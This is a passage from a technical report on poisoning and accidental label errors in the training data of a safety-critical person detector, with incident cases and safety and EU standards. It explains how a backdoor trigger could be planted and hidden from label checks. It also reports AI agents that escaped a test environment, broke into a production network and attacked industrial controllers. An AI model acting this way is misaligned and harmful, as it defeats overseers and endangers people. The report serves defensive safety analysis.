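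Poisoning a person detector requires less of this knowledge, because anyone can recognise a person in a picture. Turning a missed detection into an accident is harder, because someone has to be in the truck's path and any other sensor that could stop the truck has to fail too.

### Public cases of poisoning

Attacks on machine learning have produced "relatively few documented operational incidents", according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026). The paper says attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and supply-chain compromise to sophisticated attacks on the model itself. It isn't independent confirmation of the work by Apruzzese and colleagues, because that work is one of the two sources it cites, and Kathrin Grosse is a lead author. The attackers' preference is only partly reassuring, because a supply-chain compromise could also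 deliver a backdoored backbone to the truck's maker.

The best-known case is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that posted offensive messages in 2016. The culprits were ordinary users, some organised on an internet message board, who mostly wanted to embarrass Microsoft or amuse themselves. Tay is usually counted as poisoning, but some of its worst messages came from a function that repeated what users typed, which required no learning. Microsoft took it offline within a day, and nobody's physical safety was at stake.

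The 2020 VirusTotal case looks more like deliberate poisoning. Someone used a tool to generate many variants of a ransomware sample and uploaded them to the service, where security companies share suspicious files. Many of the variants couldn't run, yet several companies' products classified them as that ransomware. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed the unusual number of reports. Nobody has publicly identified the uploader or established a motive, so it could have been a test or a prank. The target was malware detection rather than machinery. To a security company, the result would have looked much like the filter mistake that one survey respondent described.

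In October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. The company said the interference had affected a research project but no commercial products, and it denied rumours that it had lost tens of millions of dollars. According to press reports, the intern had tampered with the training code and was unhappy about how the company allocated computing resources. If so, this was sabotage of training but not data poisoning. The case did not involve physical safety, but it is the best evidence that a trusted person with a petty motive will attack a training pipeline.

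A state-aligned campaign may be the largest recent attempt. In 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that a pro-Russian network called Pravda had published 3.6 million articles in the previous year, and that leading chatbots repeated its false claims about a third of the time. But many chatbots search the web while they answer, so they may have found the articles that way without ever training on them. The aim was political, and the method depends on models that take in text from the open internet, which the truck's detector doesn't do.

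The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face could in principle have been much more serious for makers of safety components, because developers download pretrained models and data sets from its platform. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the US consultancy Booz Allen, says that a model found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another company's production network.

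The intrusion isn't a known case of poisoning, because it's unclear from Booz Allen's description whether the agents altered any hosted models or data sets. A manufacturer that downloaded its backbone from the platform around that time could compare the file with a copy from before July.

In the confirmed cases, the people who interfered with a model either used a channel open to the public or already worked for the company. The truck's maker has closed the public channel, which leaves insiders.

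### Whether cheaper intrusion favours poisoning

AI may soon make it much easier for outsiders to get into a plant's network. In October 2026, Booz Allen reported on tests in which AI models attacked an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant, with real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the operators told the models which parts of the network to attack but gave them no code or engineering documents. The models achieved all eight objectives. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the zone that controls the machines.

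Several of the results concern safety directly. One model found a protective relay, a device that cuts the power when it senses an electrical fault, and worked out how to impersonate the partner the relay was trying to contact. Another model took administrator control of the robotic arm and moved it. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), this model had also mapped the arm's protection zones and movement limits. An attacker who could change such zones would have little reason to poison a person detector.

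The tests have clear limits. Booz Allen did not name the models, and it chose both the objectives and the environment. Human operators approved every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect. Eurasia Review points out that independent researchers must replicate the tests before anyone can say how widely the results apply. Some defences also worked for a while. One controller rejected a stop command at first, and a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely.

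Other experiments support this but show how much help the models still need. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* describes how researchers at the security company Forescout used AI to adapt an attack from one industrial controller to another. This took about eight and a half hours and $536 in model fees, and the researchers had to steer the model away from several dead ends.

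Training data usually sit on an office network or with a cloud provider. In Booz Allen's separate tests on an ordinary company network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos took administrator control on every attempt when it had a stolen employee password, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. So breaking in is getting easier for someone who wants to poison the truck's data, as well as for someone who wants to sabotage a warehouse.

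A simple cost comparison shows which attack benefits more. Let E be the cost of breaking into one network, D the further cost of sabotaging one site, and W the further cost of poisoning the maker's data, which includes planning around the release test and waiting for the next model. Attacking n sites directly costs n(E + D), and poisoning the data once costs E + W. Poisoning is cheaper when

n > (E + W) / (E + D)

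Suppose E is 100 days of work, D is 20 and W is 60. The right-hand side is then 160/120, or about 1.3, so poisoning takes less work than direct sabotage for an attacker who wants to hit two or more sites. If AI cuts E to 5 days, the right-hand side rises to 65/25, or 2.6, and poisoning takes less work only for three or more sites. As long as poisoning takes more work after the break-in than sabotaging one site does, easier break-ins favour direct attacks.

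These numbers are invented, and the formula makes poisoning look more attractive than it is because it omits the cost of bringing a trigger to every site. It also omits the malicious software update, which needs the same break-in at the maker and reaches the same trucks. Cheaper intrusion would reduce the cost of both attacks by the same amount, so it wouldn't affect the choice between them.

AI could also reduce D and W. Help Net Security says that a lack of engineering knowledge, which a model might provide, has kept attackers from wrecking plants. A model could also choose which images to alter, but it can't make the truck's maker retrain sooner. Operators may respond by protecting their plants better. If component makers don't also protect their training data better, poisoning would become relatively more attractive. Recent attacks have caused physical damage without data poisoning. In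 the six months before October 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI.

### What the absence of known cases proves

None of the cases above involved a certified ML component. How reassuring this is depends on how many such components have been in use and how likely anyone would be to find out about an attack.

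Suppose that certified components have accumulated 300 component-years, for example 100 products in use for three years each, and that an attack has a 10% chance of becoming publicly known. Both numbers are invented. If attacks happen independently at a rate of λ per component-year, the expected number of known cases is 300 × 0.1 × λ, or 30λ, and the probability of having none is

e^(−30λ)

This probability falls to 5% when λ is about 0.1, so the record rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one attack per component every ten years. At that rate, about 30 attacks would have happened, and there would still be a 5% chance that nobody had heard of any.

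Ordinary assumptions can produce the 10% figure. If a maker notices half of all attacks, recognises half of those as deliberate and lets 40% of those become public, then 10% of attacks become public (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1). ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 and confirmed the case two months later, after rumours had spread online. A backdoor that nobody has triggered would be even harder to notice.

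The way people collect incidents lowers the chance further. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) found no established procedure for reporting AI security incidents, and most of the databases it reviewed rely on media articles. It also defines an AI security incident as one that leads to harm, such as injury or property damage. A backdoor that the truck's maker found and removed before release would fall outside this definition, although the paper has a separate category for vulnerabilities.

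The lack of known cases is still some evidence that attacks are rare. The chance of hearing of no attacks would be 5% if the true rate were 0.1 per component-year and 97% if it were 0.001, so the lack of known cases favours the lower rate by about 20 to 1. But it hardly distinguishes 0.001 from 0.01, because at 0.01 the chance would still be 74%.

Assuming that attacks are independent also makes the record look more informative than it is. If several of the 100 products use the same backbone, a single attack on the backbone's vendor could affect all of them, so incident-free years in one product add little evidence to those in another.

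To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.001, the industry would need 30,000 component-years without a known case. With 100 products in use, that would take 300 years, or 30 years if every attack became known.

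## Accidental data corruption compared with deliberate poisoning

No known case of poisoning involves a certified safety component, but researchers who check image data closely almost always find wrong or missing labels. The maker of the warehouse truck can therefore be nearly certain that its 200,000 training images contain accidental errors, though it can only guess whether any errors are deliberate. The damage depends less on the number of errors than on where they occur, so accidental errors don't necessarily deserve more attention just because they are more likely to be present.

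### How common accidental errors are

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used collections of images, text and sound for wrong labels. A program compared the labels with a trained model's predictions and flagged the doubtful ones. Five paid online workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a random sample of them in the two largest collections. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.12% for quick sketches. The true rates are probably higher, because nobody checked the unflagged labels.

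Most of those errors are wrong labels. In data for object detectors, labellers more often leave out a box than mislabel one. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four well-known image collections and asked at least 11 people to classify each object. The table gives the errors they found as a percentage of the original number of boxes. "Clear objects" are at least 40 pixels high, with at least 80% of the classifications favouring one answer.

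| Collection | Missing boxes, all objects | Missing boxes, clear objects | Misplaced boxes, clear objects | Wrong class, clear objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 44.1% | 7.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 11.6% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| KITTI (driving) | 57.4% | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes (driving) | 8.4% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The 57.4% for KITTI overstates the labellers' mistakes because Penquitt and colleagues counted objects as missing even in regions that KITTI's creators had marked to be ignored. The figures for clear objects are a better guide to honest oversights.

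Pedestrians may be labelled less accurately than other objects. In an earlier study of 1,497 KITTI images, *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) reported that between 18% and 49% of pedestrians had a missing or badly placed box, depending on how small or doubtful a pedestrian they included. Their results give a lower estimate of about 13%, by the same formula, if one counts only clear pedestrians at least 40 pixels high and outside the ignored regions. Of these, 42 had no box and 87 had a badly placed one.

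Paying professionals doesn't prevent such errors. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) examined driving data labelled by leading commercial suppliers. They found errors in 32 of 46 scenes published by the ride-hailing company Lyft. In one 15-second scene from their own organisation's data, the labellers had missed 24 objects entirely, though the scene had apparently already failed an audit and so may be worse than most. The researchers also found a motorcycle that both the labellers and the internal auditors had overlooked. It was close to the car, but other vehicles hid it for all but a fraction of a second.

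Labellers tend to miss objects that are hard to see. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) corrected the labels on 97 images from the KITTI driving dataset, adding 430 boxes to the original 566. Almost all the added boxes were for cars, most of them half hidden, far away or cut off at the edge of the picture. The equivalent in a warehouse would be a missing label for a person crouching behind a pallet.

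Hardware can corrupt training too. A faulty chip sometimes returns a wrong result without raising an error, a problem called silent data corruption. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), this caused 1.4% of the unexpected chip interruptions during the training of Llama 3, a large language model. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by the developers of Gemini, another large model, that such errors could affect training every week or two. It also reports that some errors fade as training continues while others cause lasting damage. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) warns that a single event may degrade a model, but it relies on simulated faults.

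This is a much smaller risk for the truck's maker. If a training run on 10,000 chips has one silent error a week, a maker that fine-tunes its detector on eight similar chips for a week would have about a 0.08% chance of an error. The error would also have no particular connection with crouching people or any other group.

None of these audits covers data from a certified safety component, and most of the driving data come from public research collections. A manufacturer that must pass a safety assessment may label more carefully. But the suppliers Kang and colleagues studied also worked for an organisation that cared about safety and audited their labels.

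### Random, systematic and chosen errors

A random error is equally likely in any image, while a systematic error follows a rule and so affects every image of a certain kind. For example, a program that converts labels between file formats might drop every bounding box that touches the edge of the image.

In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) found a systematic labelling error in two public data sets and one belonging to a truck manufacturer. A rotating laser scanner typically needs a tenth of a second to sweep its surroundings, and a vehicle at motorway speed moves three metres in that time. The labels are supposed to show where each object was at one fixed moment in the sweep, but the labellers seem to have fitted boxes to laser points from other moments. Some boxes were up to 2.5 metres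 out of place. Fast-moving objects were affected most, and a check of only parked cars would not have revealed the error.

Instructions are another source of systematic errors. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) sorts problems described in interviews with 20 experts on data for automated driving into 18 types, including ambiguous instructions, badly synchronised sensors and rare situations that the guidelines don't cover. One expert recalled uncertainty about whether to mark a pedestrian on a scooter. Another said that labelling teams get no feedback while they work, so they repeat their mistakes. None of the 18 types is deliberate falsification, but the researchers dropped every problem that came up three times or fewer, so its absence from the list doesn't mean it never happens.

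These errors behave differently in the truck example. Suppose 400 of the 200,000 training images show a person crouching behind a pallet.

| Cause | Images corrupted | Share of all images | Corrupted among the 400 | Probability the detector learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors at a rate of 3% | 6,000 | 3% | about 12 | 0.97 |
| An attacker who picks 200 of the 400 | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 0.5 |
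| An instruction to skip partly hidden people | at least 400 | at least 0.2% | 400 | 0 |

Random errors corrupt thirty times as many images as the attacker does, but very few of the 400 images that matter. The probability that they corrupt more than 30 of those 400 is below one in 100,000. The instruction, which involves no attacker, does the most damage to this group.

The attacker in the table needs more access than the labeller in earlier examples. If the suppliers distribute images at random, someone who labels 1% of them would see about four of the 400. One of the two labelling companies, which handles half of the images, would see about 200.

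To see why concentration matters so much, suppose the detector can't tell the 400 pictures apart and the box is missing in a share c of them. Let p be the probability of a person that the detector assigns to such a picture. With the loss that developers normally use for yes-or-no answers, the average error on these pictures is

−(1 − c) · ln p − c · ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = 1 − c, so training pushes the detector towards that value. If it reports a person whenever p is above 0.5, it still reports the person as long as boxes are missing from fewer than half of the pictures. With a more cautious threshold of 0.3, it could tolerate missing boxes in up to 70% of them. Real detectors also learn from people in other positions, which may help them recognise someone crouching despite the missing boxes.

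An attacker can use the same arithmetic. Suppose that 200 of the 400 pictures show blue pallets, and the attacker deletes the boxes only in those. The detector can use colour to tell the two groups of pictures apart, so c is 1 for people behind blue pallets and 0 for people behind other pallets. The attacker has altered no more images than before, but the detector now reliably misses one group instead of being unsure about everybody who crouches.

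Intent matters in the release test. About 40 of the 20,000 test images would show someone crouching behind a pallet, and 20 of those pallets would be blue. Twenty additional misses would show up only in a separate count of crouching people, and an attacker who knew about that count would try to get around it. Someone who writes a bad labeling instruction by mistake isn't trying to evade the test. But if the people who label the test images follow the same instruction, the mistake can be as well hidden as an attack by someone who labels both the training and test images.

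### How much label noise a model tolerates

Machine-learning researchers have often treated label noise as a minor problem. Northcutt and colleagues cite earlier work claiming that deep networks are naturally robust to it. *Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* (2026) supports this claim for factory inspection. When the researchers introduced random errors into 5% of the labels in a large collection of product defects, the average precision of a detector trained on it fell by only 0.006.

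That experiment tested a single noise level, so it doesn't show how much noise would be too much. It also used random errors, which the formula above predicts to be harmless at 5%. Real errors are less evenly spread. Northcutt and colleagues say the errors they confirmed were mainly systematic, for example because two kinds of animal look alike.

Their comparison of large and small networks suggests that models learn such patterns. On mislabelled images, the larger networks agreed with the wrong labels more often than the smaller ones did, and with the corrected labels less often. About 6% of the test labels were wrong in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and the larger networks still performed better on it overall. But the researchers calculated that a small network would outperform a larger one of the same design if the share of mislabelled test images rose by another 6%. A maker who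 trusted the uncorrected test would then pick the wrong model and have no way of noticing.

KITTI is a more direct example of what happens when labels consistently leave something out. Penquitt and colleagues tested three detectors trained on the original KITTI labels. Their average precision was 65 to 79 out of 100 when measured against those labels, but only about 27 against the more complete labels. The same test included three general-purpose detectors that had not been fine-tuned on KITTI. Two of these scored clearly higher against the more complete labels, one rising from 29 to 39, and the third hardly changed.

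The fine-tuned detectors had apparently learned to miss objects that KITTI's labellers had missed or ignored, and they scored better against the original labels as a result. Some of the drop has a less worrying explanation, because many of the added objects are small and distant, and KITTI's builders had excluded some of them on purpose. But the general-purpose detectors' better scores suggest that a fair number of the objects were detectable.

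For the truck's maker, the overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of safety. A data set with 3% random errors could produce a reliable detector, while one with 0.2% errors could produce a detector that ignores people behind pallets.

### Triggers that nobody planted

If concentration causes the damage, backdoors should sometimes arise by accident. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 patterns that worked like the triggers of planted backdoors. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65 of them.

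Tao and colleagues consider these natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones, because an attacker can exploit either. That is true once the attacker knows the pattern, but they must first search the model for one and take whatever they find, whereas someone who poisons the data can choose a sticker that nobody will notice. However, an attacker who can buy a truck and extract its detector can do this search without access to the training pipeline. Because backdoors can occur naturally, finding a suspicious pattern when the maker scans the purchased backbone doesn't prove that someone at the vendor put it there.

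Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, use a similar name for something else. They searched two large image collections for everyday objects that appear alongside many other things, such as jeans, which appear in pictures of guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas. These pictures are harmless if they are labelled correctly. The researchers then gave the pictures containing the chosen object a wrong label, so that these made up 20% of the training data. For one of the collections, the resulting models gave the wrong label to 68% of new pictures containing the object, and their accuracy on other pictures fell from 79% to 72%.

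An object that occurs naturally in the data becomes a trigger only if the labels are consistently wrong when it is present. An attacker or a careless labelling instruction can cause this. If labellers are told to skip partly hidden people, the truck's detector is trained on hundreds of pictures in which a person behind a pallet has no bounding box, and the pallet becomes an unintended trigger.

This accidental trigger could hurt more people than the helmet sticker would. Wenger and colleagues excluded triggers such as human hands because they appear in so many pictures that they would set off the backdoor unintentionally. An attacker would avoid pallets in a warehouse for the same reason. Nobody chooses an accidental trigger, so it can be something the truck encounters every hour. That also makes it easier to discover, because workers would soon report that the truck brakes late for people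 behind pallets, while a sticker that appears once would not produce a pattern of complaints.

The badly configured filter that one respondent described to Grosse and colleagues is a harder case, because every label in that data set may have been correct. The data set contained too many samples from one malware family, so checking samples one at a time would not have exposed the fault. Here too, concentration caused the damage. An attacker who flooded the company with samples could cause the same imbalance, but would try to avoid the drop in performance that revealed the filter mistake.

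### Whether good data checks make poisoning a side issue

A manufacturer might reasonably argue that it should concentrate on data quality and rely on that to address poisoning too. A reviewer who restores a missing bounding box doesn't need to know why it was missing. Accidental errors are certain to exist, so the work is useful even if no attacker ever appears.

How well label checks protect against poisoning depends on how the maker does them. Suppose reviewers relabel 2,000 images chosen at random from a training set of 200,000. If the ordinary error rate is 3%, they will find about 60 errors. If an attacker has also corrupted 200 images, the sample will contain about two of them, with an 86% chance of at least one. The reviewers would correct those two with no reason to think they differed from the ordinary errors, and the other 198 or so would stay in the training data.

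Checking all 400 pictures of people crouching behind pallets takes a fifth as many images and would expose the attack at once, since half of the boxes would be missing. It would also expose the bad instruction, unless the reviewers followed it themselves. In this example, the same check works against an accident and an attack because both affect a group that a safety engineer would think to check.

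Software can help find errors outside such groups. Penquitt and colleagues ran a general-purpose object detector on their four collections and ranked the detections that had no matching box by confidence score. With the best setting for each collection, this simple method found 44% to 62% of the real label errors, and 28% to 57% of its warnings were correct. Three methods designed specifically to find label errors did worse, although two of them had performed well on artificial errors.

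A check like this would make it harder for the labeller with the helmet sticker to go unnoticed. The outside detector has never learned to ignore workers with the sticker, so it should recognise one standing in good light and report the missing box. Many of the errors it missed in the experiment probably involved small or half-hidden objects. If 25 warnings all concerned people with the same sticker, a reviewer might question the pattern.

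Reviewing the warnings badly can add more errors than it removes. Penquitt and colleagues found this with the low-quality review methods in their study of pedestrians. The cheapest method, asking 11 people whether a box contained a pedestrian, introduced several hundred new errors.

An attacker can adapt to known checks. Someone who knows that the maker looks for missing boxes around clearly visible people could delete only the boxes of partly hidden people, where honest labellers also make mistakes. Acceptance rules can help the attacker too. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), which presents a collection of pictures of damaged infrastructure, reports that the team returned a batch to its labelling supplier if more than 10% of the labels were false or missing. Under that rule, if a labeller left out 50 boxes in 2,000 images with one person in each, the error rate would be 2.5% and the batch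 would pass. The team also corrected the errors it found in accepted batches, so some of the 50 boxes might be restored.

Adapting to the checks has drawbacks for the attacker, though. A backdoor that works only when the person is partly hidden gives the attacker fewer chances to use it, and the attacker has to know what the checks are. An engineer at the truck's maker may know them all, and so is a more serious problem than the labeller, who would know little about them.

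Wenger and colleagues' results appear to strengthen the case for adaptation, because four established defences failed against their backdoors. Three of the defences are designed to detect poisoned images. Two detected fewer than 10% of them. The third detected 65%, but removing those images and retraining reduced the attack's success by only 4% on average. The fourth defence is designed to identify the attacker's target label, and did so for 16% of the models.

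But one in five of the training images in that experiment had a wrong label. A person checking 20 of them would expect to find four mistakes, so ordinary label checking would have revealed the attack that the specialised defences missed. The result is a reason not to rely on automatic backdoor detection, but it doesn't show that poisoned data survives good data-quality work.

The argument for relying on data quality is therefore fairly strong when the attacker alters labels. It is weaker when the attacker chooses a feature that no safety engineer would list and hides the change among ordinary labelling errors, and it does not apply when the attacker is the backbone vendor.

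## When standards require a deliberate attack to be considered

Whether to consider poisoning is not entirely up to the maker of the warehouse truck. The general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends a security analysis if an attack is reasonably foreseeable. From 20 January 2027, EU law will also require machine makers to protect safety-critical data against intentional corruption. Neither text gives a numerical threshold for how likely an attack has to be, although functional safety otherwise relies heavily on numbers.

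### Why an attacker has no failure rate

Engineers can measure how often hardware fails. Suppose a manufacturer runs 1,000 relays for 10,000 hours each and five of them fail dangerously. Five failures in 10 million hours is a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A safety function at SIL 2 must have fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, so one such relay would account for half of that limit.

Past failure rates can predict how often relays will fail because the physical causes stay the same, whereas an attacker can read the safety case, wait for a good moment and change plans when a defence appears. Redundancy also helps less against an attack than against random faults, because one sticker might hide a person from two sensors that use the same backdoored backbone.

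An attack can also invalidate rates that engineers have already measured. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a chapter on the security clauses of two safety standards, describes a chemical reactor that, from experience, is expected to overheat no more than once a year. If an intruder makes it overheat every day, the safety analysis no longer holds, even though every component works as before.

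In principle, the maker could still write the rate of injuries from poisoning as a product:

a · s · h

Here a is the number of attempts per year, s is the chance that an attempt puts a working backdoor into the released model, and h is the chance that the backdoor then injures someone. The maker can roughly estimate s from experiments and h from knowledge of the warehouse, but without known cases there is almost no basis for estimating a. If a could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1, the result is uncertain by a factor of 100, however carefully the maker estimates s and h.

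IEC 61508 assigns a failure rate to neither attacks nor programming mistakes. For programming mistakes, it calls for more rigorous development methods at higher safety integrity levels. Poisoned data would leave the same kind of systematic fault in the truck's detector, but methods for preventing honest mistakes are designed on the assumption that nobody is trying to get around them. The IET, a British engineering institution, lists problems that arise where safety meets security, including the difference between quantitative and qualitative estimates of likelihood and the fact that safety analysis is static while security keeps changing.

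### What the safety standards ask for

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires developers to determine hazards "under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances", which explicitly include malevolent or unauthorised action. If they find that such action is reasonably foreseeable, they "should" analyse the security threats. If they identify threats, they "should" look for vulnerabilities and specify security requirements.

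In these standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The truck's maker must therefore ask whether an attack is foreseeable, but the standard only recommends the analysis that follows. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* notes that the standard requires no specific protective measures, and concludes that the standard's security clauses are inadequate.

IEC 61511, the version for process plants, is stricter. It requires a security risk assessment of every safety system, even if no one has judged an attack foreseeable. The assessment must describe the threats, including human error, and their likelihood, and must consider every phase from design to maintenance. A note allows the plant's operator to be responsible for the assessment when it has the necessary information. This is awkward for a trained model, because the operator knows the plant's network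 but has probably never seen the supplier's training labels.

Safety specifications sometimes leave out attacks. The OPC Foundation, which publishes specifications for industrial communication, says that one of its functional-safety documents describes no measures against malevolent attacks and assumes that the underlying mechanisms are secure enough. It calls for a separate threat analysis of the finished application, which would come months after the truck's training data was collected.

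### The Machinery Regulation's corruption clause

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), goes further than IEC 61508. Manufacturers must identify the software and data critical for a machine's compliance with its safety requirements and protect them adequately against "accidental or intentional corruption". This clause does not mention foreseeability, but a separate one requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation.

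The regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. A Cyprus News Agency report from October 2026 gives the date as 14 January, as the original text did before the EU corrected it. Machines already on the market under the directive may stay there.

The truck's released weights clearly count as critical software or data, because changing them could stop the truck from detecting people. It is less clear whether the 200,000 training images count. Much of the corruption clause concerns the machine itself, along with devices connected to it and software installed on it. But the sentence about data does not require the data to be on the machine, and the labels largely determine whether the detector meets its safety requirements. The wider reading, which covers the images, makes more sense because protecting the weights achieves little if they already contain a backdoor. No authority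 has had to settle the question yet, because the clause does not apply until January.

The clause also requires the machine to collect evidence of changes to its software. This evidence would help an investigator find weights that someone had replaced on the truck, but a poisoned model from the maker's own release process would show up only as an ordinary update.

A European standard, EN 50742, is meant to explain how to comply. It had reached its final draft in 2026, according to IBF Solutions, which advises manufacturers on machinery rules. The standard covers software and data "if they could influence the safety of the machinery", according to the German standards institute's project page (DIN, *Safety of machinery*, 2026). Training images fit that description, though the draft's scope doesn't mention them.

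### Rules written for AI

The European Union amended its AI rules in July 2026 so that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the part of the AI Act containing Article 15, which names data poisoning. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

European trade unions object to the delay. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion piece written for the European Trade Union Confederation, gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. It argues that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to AI Act rules such as those on data governance and cybersecurity, and that voluntary use of AI standards cannot fill the gap.

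For poisoning, the gap is narrower than the unions suggest, because the corruption clause applies about 18 months before the August 2028 deadline and covers intentional changes whether or not the machine uses AI. But until the deadline, a manufacturer could argue that the clause protects the finished model and not its training data.

Other industries have additional standards. For road vehicles, ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity, and ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI. The stated scope of ISO/PAS 8800 includes inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. A backdoor could cause a systematic error, but the scope does not mention attackers.

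EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, asks applicants in a 2024 concept paper to identify security risks to an AI system and its data sets. That is broad enough to include altered training data. The paper is guidance rather than law, but the July 2026 amendment requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

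Under IEC 61508, the duty to consider an attack depends on whether the attack is foreseeable. The standard doesn't name individual methods of attack, so a machine maker doesn't need to wait for a document such as ISO/IEC TS 22440, on functional safety and AI, before considering poisoning.

### Grading the attacker

Once a maker decides that an attack is foreseeable, it still has to decide how strong an attacker to plan for. IEC 61508 refers developers to IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. It uses four security levels:

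| Security level | Attacker's means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violation | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | General | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extensive | Specific to control systems | High |

A security level describes the attacker that a system should withstand. It does not measure how often such an attacker will attack, so level 3 cannot replace a failure rate and has no fixed relation to SIL 3. A manufacturer might choose level 4 because an attack would be catastrophic, even if it does not expect one.

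The table works well for outsiders, whose skills and resources tend to grow together. It works less well for the truck's labeller, who needs only simple means and general skills but may have a strong personal motive. More importantly, the labeller already has permission to edit the labels, so the maker could build a network that keeps out a state's hackers and still accept every box deletion the labeller makes.

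### Following IEC 62443 on the factory floor

Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, is more optimistic about what the standards can do. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, he says companies that follow IEC 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI". His reason is that the series divides a plant into zones and allows only approved communication between them, through channels called conduits. The network therefore blocks an AI component from communicating outside its zone unless the operator allows it.

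This is sound advice when an AI tool sends production data to an outside service, or when an intruder wants to control the tool remotely. It does not help with a truck whose model was already poisoned on delivery. The helmet sticker reaches the detector through the camera, and the detector's failure to report a person causes no suspicious network traffic, so the truck could still fail to brake even if it were permanently offline.

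Reynolds could reply that the series covers more than plant networks. Part 4-1, on secure product development, also covers the security of the development environment and of purchased components. A manufacturer could apply it to the computers that hold the training data and to the purchased backbone. This would make it harder for an intruder to edit the labels, but authorised labellers would still send their work through an approved conduit.

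In the same Food Engineering article, Sean Tufts of the security company Claroty recommends checking third-party models before using them in a plant. This addresses the gap that zones leave open, although a check without the right trigger may miss the poisoning. Reynolds's claim therefore holds for attacks on AI or misuse of it over a network during operation, but not for poisoning before delivery.

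### A score in place of a rate

Security teams often use a score in place of the missing rate. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) scored 42 threats to self-driving vehicles using DREAD, a method that averages five marks. Model poisoning tied with five other threats for the highest score, 3.8. Sensor-identity spoofing, in which an attacker impersonates one of the vehicle's sensors and sends false readings, scored 3.

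| Mark | Sensor-identity spoofing | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 4 | 4 |
| Reproducibility | 4 | 4 |
| Exploitability | 3 | 3 |
| Affected users | 1 | 4 |
| Discoverability | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.8 |

The two threats have the same mark for exploitability, which is how easily someone can carry out the attack, so poisoning's higher overall score doesn't show that it is the likelier attack. Three quarters of the gap (0.6 of 0.8) comes from a measure of impact, the number of people affected. Poisoning presumably scores higher on this measure because one poisoned model could go into many vehicles, while a false sensor affects only one.

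The other 0.2 comes from discoverability, which in DREAD usually means how easily an attacker can find the weakness. This is somewhat relevant to likelihood, but it is only one point on one scale, and the paper does not explain it. None of the five marks measures whether anyone has a reason to attack.

Wong Paz and colleagues make a similar point about smashing a vehicle's sensors. They call its score of 2.8 relatively high because the attack is easy to do, but they expect it to be rare in practice, and they make no comparable comment about poisoning.

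The scores also depend on how the researchers describe a threat. A separate entry called "machine learning tampering" has a vague description but also concerns altered data, and it got the lowest score in the list, 2.4. Three of the 42 totals do not match the average of their marks, although the totals for poisoning and sensor spoofing do. The truck's maker could use such a list to check for threats it has missed, but not to decide which threat is more likely.

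### Whether poisoning is reasonably foreseeable

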